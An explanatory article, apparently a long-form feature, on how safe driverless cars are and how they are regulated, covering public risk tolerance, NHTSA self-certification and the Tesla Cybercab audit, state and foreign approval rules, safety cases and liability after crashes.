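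Engineers have at least one usable rule for the rare true dilemma. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Chris Gerdes, who worked on the problem with Ford, bases it on the duty of care that drivers already owe each other. If a cyclist swerves in front of the car, the car should do everything it can to avoid her, including crossing a double yellow line when the other lane is empty. But it shouldn't steer into someone who has done nothing wrong, even if a calculation suggests that fewer people would be hurt. Koopman and Widen describe a similar rule and acknowledge that a car that won't swerve into a pedestrian might hit a tree and kill several passengers. They still find the rule defensible, since such cases should be a small share of crashes and nobody has agreed on a better one.

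### What people ask for

For a 2019 paper, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people about how much traffic risk they would accept. Some judged risks from human drivers and others from driverless cars. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to accept them equally often. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the current traffic risk.

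Four times as safe means 75% fewer crashes, and 100 times means 99% fewer. Waymo's cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers by the company's own figures for injury crashes, and about three times as safe by the 68% reduction IIHS found in police-reportable crashes. Waymo's fleet is therefore close to what the respondents would tolerate but far from what half of them hoped for.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan looked for the reasons behind such demands in three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021. One reason was that people tend to think they drive better than average. A woman who believes she has half the average crash risk will see a car that is 30% safer than average as 40% more dangerous than driving herself. If she is actually an average driver, she turns down a car that would make her safer. The researchers found this belief hard to correct.

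Another reason was distrust of algorithms. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

Polls also show a lot of fear. In early 2025, about six in ten US drivers told the motoring organisation AAA that they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 13% said they would trust one. Koopman writes that such concerns have persisted into 2026. In *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values*, Lazarus reports an Australian study in which 42% of participants said they would never send their children alone in an automated vehicle, and only 7% said they definitely would. But most people who answer such polls have never been in a driverless car, and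 Waymo's ride counts suggest many people are willing to ride in one when they can.

### Is it bias?

Some of this is bias. Most drivers can't be much safer than average, and pedestrians face the drivers who are actually on the road, however safe those drivers think they are. In Dietvorst's experiments, participants who abandoned the better forecaster could expect to lose money by doing so.

Unlike a driverless car, that forecasting model couldn't kill anyone with a mistake, and the participants could see how large its errors were. A car that drives into a closed freeway lane may do no harm, but the error suggests that its software lacks some basic ability and may have other undiscovered faults. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which automated cars crash or hand over control are routine for people. Because the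 cars share software, one car's mistake is also evidence about the others. It is reasonable to lose more trust after such a mistake than after a human driver's.

Suppose, as an invented example, that you start out 10% sure that a fleet has many hidden faults, and that a bizarre mistake is 10 times as likely from a faulty fleet as from a sound one. After seeing one such mistake, you should be about 53% sure that the fleet is faulty. Now suppose a faulty fleet has a serious crash every 10 million miles on average and a sound one every 100 million. If the cars then drive 50 million miles without a serious crash, you should be only about 1% sure that the fleet is faulty.

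But miles driven before a software change count for less than miles driven after it. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. If only the latest 10 million of those miles applied to the current version, the probability that the fleet was faulty would still be about 31%.

By this reasoning, one more strange mistake on a city street in Phoenix should barely change the estimate of how often Waymo's cars injure people there. A mistake on a freeway should count for much more, because Waymo's freeway record is short and its June repair didn't work. Tesla's taxis had driven only a few million driverless miles by October, so a single mistake is still a large part of the evidence about them.

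Koopman expects the public to keep judging driverless cars one incident at a time, though he accepts that this isn't the best way to minimise total harm. Each incident can show engineers what to fix. But the people the cars didn't hit never appear in the news, and only the crash rate can show how many there are.

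## Who checks a driverless car, and who answers when it fails?

A passenger can't inspect the software in a driverless taxi, and the crash rates she can look up come mostly from the company that runs it. Airline passengers can't inspect their aircraft either, but a regulator has certified the design, and independent investigators publish what they learn from crashes. How closely outsiders check a driverless car depends on where it drives.

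### Self-certification in the United States

NHTSA sets standards for how a vehicle's brakes, lights, mirrors and other equipment must perform. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet these standards and can then sell them without the agency's approval. The agency checks afterwards, and can demand documents, test vehicles and order a recall if it finds a defect that puts people at unreasonable risk, even in a vehicle that meets every standard.

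None of the standards tests how well a car drives. Traditionally the federal government regulated vehicles and the states licensed drivers. In a driverless car the software does the driver's job but counts as part of the vehicle, so a company can certify the car without showing anyone that it stops at red lights.

NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview carried by Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. As of July 2026, the agency had not yet asked the public for comments.

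Until then, NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports. Its 2021 Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, eased some of these duties. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. They also no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

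The campaign group Consumer Reports objected that the amendment did little about companies that fail to report crashes. This is a weakness because the agency often has no other way to learn of a minor crash. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had filed a false report about its San Francisco crash, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

The reports' worst omission is still mileage, without which nobody can calculate crash rates. Companies also don't have to disclose whether a person was supervising those miles, and IIHS considers the reporting system too weak for continuous monitoring as fleets expand. A monthly count of miles in each city, split by road type and by whether anyone was supervising, would fill much of this gap, and the companies presumably already have these numbers.

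### The Cybercab's missing brake pedal

The Tesla Cybercab is an unusually hard test of self-certification because it has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began charging for rides in it on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles to examine how Tesla had concluded that the car met the federal standards.

A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 questions to answer under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car that no human drives. The brake standard requires a foot control, which makes that argument difficult. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable reading of the rules under which the Cybercab complies, according to IBTimes Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of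 Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted controls to certify the car and then removed them.

A company that doesn't answer fully and truthfully faces a fine of $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala*. If each unanswered question counted as a separate violation, Tesla would reach the maximum after about 238 days.

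The first deadline for Tesla's answers was 30 September, but UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* gives it as 30 October. It reports that Tesla met the deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential. The public file contains a guide for emergency crews but nothing on how the brakes comply. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found no information in the public version of Tesla's answers. NHTSA's chief counsel can require a fuller version. By November the agency had not found that the car broke any standard.

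Zoox took the slower route of getting an exemption, which covers parts of eight standards and limits the number of its vehicles. The company also had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles fully complied. Self-certification has no such limit on numbers. Koopman told IBTimes Australia that a dispute over Tesla's interpretation of the rules could take regulators years to resolve while the cars stayed on the road.

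NHTSA's decision will settle very little about how well the Cybercab drives, since a car can drive well or hit pedestrians whether or not it has the required pedals. The rules may also change before then. NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to drop the manual brake pedal requirement for driverless cars, but the existing standards stay in force until it finishes changing them, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports.

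### The bills in Congress

The main federal bill on driverless cars, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require each manufacturer to keep a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its cars are acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case would have to address emergency vehicles, school buses and local traffic laws, according to a House Committee on Energy and Commerce memo, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). An early draft of the bill also required quarterly reports of miles driven in commercial service, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. Those reports might have supplied the missing mileage, though regulators would have had to decide whether to count empty trips.

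Consumer Reports opposed the bill because it would let manufacturers certify their own safety claims without independent verification. The bill would also override state laws on automated vehicles, possibly including California's permits. A House subcommittee passed it 12 to 11, with every Democrat voting against it, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. The full committee hadn't reached agreement by June.

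The BUILD America 250 Act, a large highway bill, did better. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the bill cleared its committee by 62 votes to 2 in May. But the full House never voted on it, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* expects Congress to extend the old highway law instead. Any bill lapses if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress convenes. In early December 2026, the United States still had no federal law requiring a safety case for a driverless car.

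### Permits in California and elsewhere

In California, a company needs separate DMV permits before it can test its cars with a driver, test them without one, or deploy them to the public. It also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission to run a taxi service.

Rules that California adopted in 2026 require 50,000 test miles in an ordinary car before a company can move to the next stage. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would drive 50,000 miles without an injury crash about 83% of the time. The requirement can expose common faults but can't show that a car is safer than a human driver.

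The same rules let the DMV restrict only the part of a service that is causing trouble, for example by limiting its speed, area or fleet size. The freeway order against Waymo is one such restriction. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the order requires the company to show that its repair works. In a NHTSA investigation, by contrast, the agency has to show that something is wrong.

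Since July 2026, California police have also been able to cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law. Before that, an officer who stopped an empty car had no driver to ticket. The company receives a notice of noncompliance rather than an ordinary fine, and must send it to the DMV. Enough notices could lead to a restriction, so they are probably more useful as data than as punishment.

Texas requires much less. Companies there need state authorisation, but they get it largely by declaring that their vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data and come to a safe stop. Washington, D.C., still requires a person behind the wheel. Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* describes a proposal to allow driverless testing and then a taxi service, with a cap of 800 cars across all companies.

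### Britain's careful and competent driver

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. Under the Act, a government authority must approve a car as self-driving before it can drive itself on the road, and a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for how it drives. A taxi service with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator.

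The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make approved cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than average human driving, but an engineer can't work out from the phrase alone how fast a car should pass a row of parked cars.

The government collected evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025 and aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow pilot taxi services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. Britain has chosen which kind of driver to use as its standard, but what that driver would do won't be settled until the principles are in force.

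UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, already puts numbers on a similar idea for cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. It models a competent and careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another vehicle is cutting in, then 0.75 seconds to start braking. The automated system must avoid any cut-in collision that this driver would avoid. Engineers can test that, but the regulation, like Waymo's NIEON model, defines how quickly the driver reacts, not whether she had already slowed down.

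In January 2026 a UN working group approved a draft of a much broader regulation that would cover driverless cars. It combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring of cars in use. The UN's vehicle forum was due to vote on it in June. Such UN rules take effect at least six months after the vote, so this one could hardly take effect before the end of 2026. It would not replace American self-certification, because the United States hasn't joined the agreement under which countries accept each other's approvals.

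The European Union requires driverless cars to be approved before they are sold. Under its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, a national authority examines the manufacturer's evidence, audits its safety management and carries out tests. The manufacturer must then keep reporting on how the cars perform. The EU also limits registrations to 1,500 driverless cars of any one model a year, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*. At that rate, registering a fleet the size of Waymo's would take about three years.

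### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe as a taxi in Phoenix, on streets up to 45 miles an hour". The manufacturer breaks it into smaller claims, supports each with evidence, and explains why the evidence is sufficient. Test results alone aren't a safety case, because the manufacturer must also explain why passing those tests makes the car safe on the road.

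ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of two voluntary standards that guide safety work on driverless cars. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The Uber car in Tempe, for example, had no faulty sensor, but its software couldn't handle a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Engineers following the standard sort situations by whether they are known or unknown and whether the car handles them safely. They then fix the known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable, though the standard can't specify exactly when to stop searching.

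UL 4600, a standard that Koopman helped to write, first appeared in 2020 and covers the safety case as a whole. It lists many things an engineer might forget, from dirty sensors to how people behave around a car with no driver. It also requires an assessment by someone independent of the developers, and road measurements that could disprove a safety claim. But it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular test, so a car can conform to UL 4600 without meeting any fixed level of safety.

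Safety cases can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a British military aircraft with a safety case, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the design flaws that led to the fire. A company writing a safety case for its own car is also tempted to assume the car is safe, and is under pressure to meet a launch date.

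### "The car stops for a school bus"

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how much a simple claim has to cover. The table gives one way to break it down.

| What must be true | Evidence before launch | What should reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises the bus, its lights and its stop arm | Tests with real buses in sun, rain and darkness, some partly hidden | A car passes a bus without slowing |
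| The car applies the local law | A review of each state's rules, including those for divided roads | A new state or a change in the law |
| The car stays stopped until the lights go off | Track tests and simulation with traffic all around the bus | A car stops and then moves off |
| No other goal overrides the stop | Tests of every rule that can make a waiting car move | A software release that changes predictions or priorities |
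| A remote agent's mistake can't send the car past | Trials with poor images and deliberately wrong answers | One wrong answer about a bus |

Waymo's August 2025 software release invalidated the claim that no other goal overrides the stop, and the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin invalidated the claim about remote help. Better recognition of buses would not have prevented the first problem. It might have prevented the second, but only because the car would not have needed to ask the agent.

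A company that wants to claim its cars illegally pass at most one in 1,000 school buses needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure, by the rule of three. It can't easily stage that many on a track. Simulation can supply them, but only if the simulated traffic includes whatever makes the real car move off when it should wait.

The company also has to decide in advance what would prove it wrong. If it claims one failure per 1,000 buses and its fleet meets 500 buses a week, it should expect an average of one failure every two weeks. If the claim is true, three or more failures in one week will happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time, or roughly once in 70 weeks, so three in a week is a reasonable trigger for a review. A failure that reveals a new cause or happens while a child is crossing should start a review at once, whatever the rate.

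A repair needs its own trigger for further action if the problem recurs. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* describes many illegal passes after Waymo's school-bus fix. The first was already evidence that the claim behind the repair was incomplete. A safety case would have been most useful at that point, if it had required Waymo to tell a regulator and restrict the cars near schools until it knew the cause.

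### Who pays when there is no driver

After an ordinary crash, the injured person claims against the driver's insurance. After a crash with a driverless taxi, the claim is against the company, which usually owns the car, runs the service and wrote the software. California requires companies to show that they can pay up to $5 million in damages. Claims get more complicated if one firm makes the car, another writes the software and a third owns the fleet, since each can blame the others.

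A 2018 British law makes the insurer pay the victim first when a car that is driving itself causes a crash. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In Germany, the keeper of a car is generally liable for the harm it causes, whoever or whatever was driving. Under both systems, the victim doesn't have to work out which piece of software failed.

American law mostly leaves liability to the courts, which can judge a driverless car as a product or as a driver. If a court treats it as a product, the victim generally has to show that it was defective, often by identifying a safer design that the manufacturer could have used. That can require experts, access to the software and years of litigation. Proving a $40,000 claim for a broken wrist could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

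If the machine is judged as a driver, the court asks what a reasonably careful person would have done. When a driverless car runs a red light and hits someone, the victim doesn't have to explain the software, just as she wouldn't have to explain what a human driver was thinking. Koopman and Widen favour this approach and would hold the manufacturer responsible for the computer's negligence. The approach has a great advantage in ordinary crashes, because courts and insurers already know how to handle them.

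But judging a driverless car as a driver could let a company off too lightly when the machine could have done better than any person. In the Santa Monica case, Waymo could argue under that standard that an attentive person would have hit the child harder. If the court judged the car as a product, her lawyers could argue that Waymo could feasibly have made it safer by programming it to pass the school at 11 miles an hour. A victim should be able to sue on either basis, and in many American courts she probably can.

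The truck bill would not have settled this dispute. It would have given the manufacturer a human driver's duties, but FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* notes that the bill expressly left liability to the courts. The EU has made product claims easier with a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

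Criminal responsibility is a separate question from compensation. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. In a car with no supervisor, there would be nobody to charge in her place. Britain's Act makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or withhold it, and managers can be liable too. Companies and their managers seem better targets than an individual programmer, who may have written one line among millions and had no say in the launch.

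### Permission first, or repairs later

Requiring approval before launch delays safe cars as well as dangerous ones. Letting companies launch first puts cars on the road sooner, but the public encounters the faults before the regulator does. Which policy does less harm depends on how likely a new fleet is to be safe and how quickly the regulator can stop an unsafe one.

Suppose a new company wants to drive 10 million miles a year in a city. If its cars are as safe as Waymo's, they will have about 31 fewer injury crashes a year than human drivers would, so waiting a year for approval would mean about 31 more crashes. If they are twice as dangerous as human drivers and the regulator takes six months to stop them, they will cause 19 extra crashes. Launching immediately would then lead to fewer crashes on average than waiting a year if the chance that the fleet is safe is above 38%. If the regulator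 takes two years, the extra crashes rise to 76 and the threshold rises to 71%. These invented cases assume that approval catches every bad fleet, which it wouldn't, but they still show why Koopman's warning about a dispute lasting years matters so much for self-certification.

A regulator can also start with a small trial, such as letting the company drive 1 million miles and stopping it if there are four or more injury crashes. A fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would average 7.6 injury crashes over that distance and would fail the trial about 94% of the time, with around four extra crashes. A fleet like Waymo's would fail less than 1% of the time. The regulator would need to know the mileage, which California already collects from companies.

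Even a successful trial would reveal little about deaths or rare situations. Waymo's cars had driven far more than a million miles before they began stopping for school buses and then driving past them.
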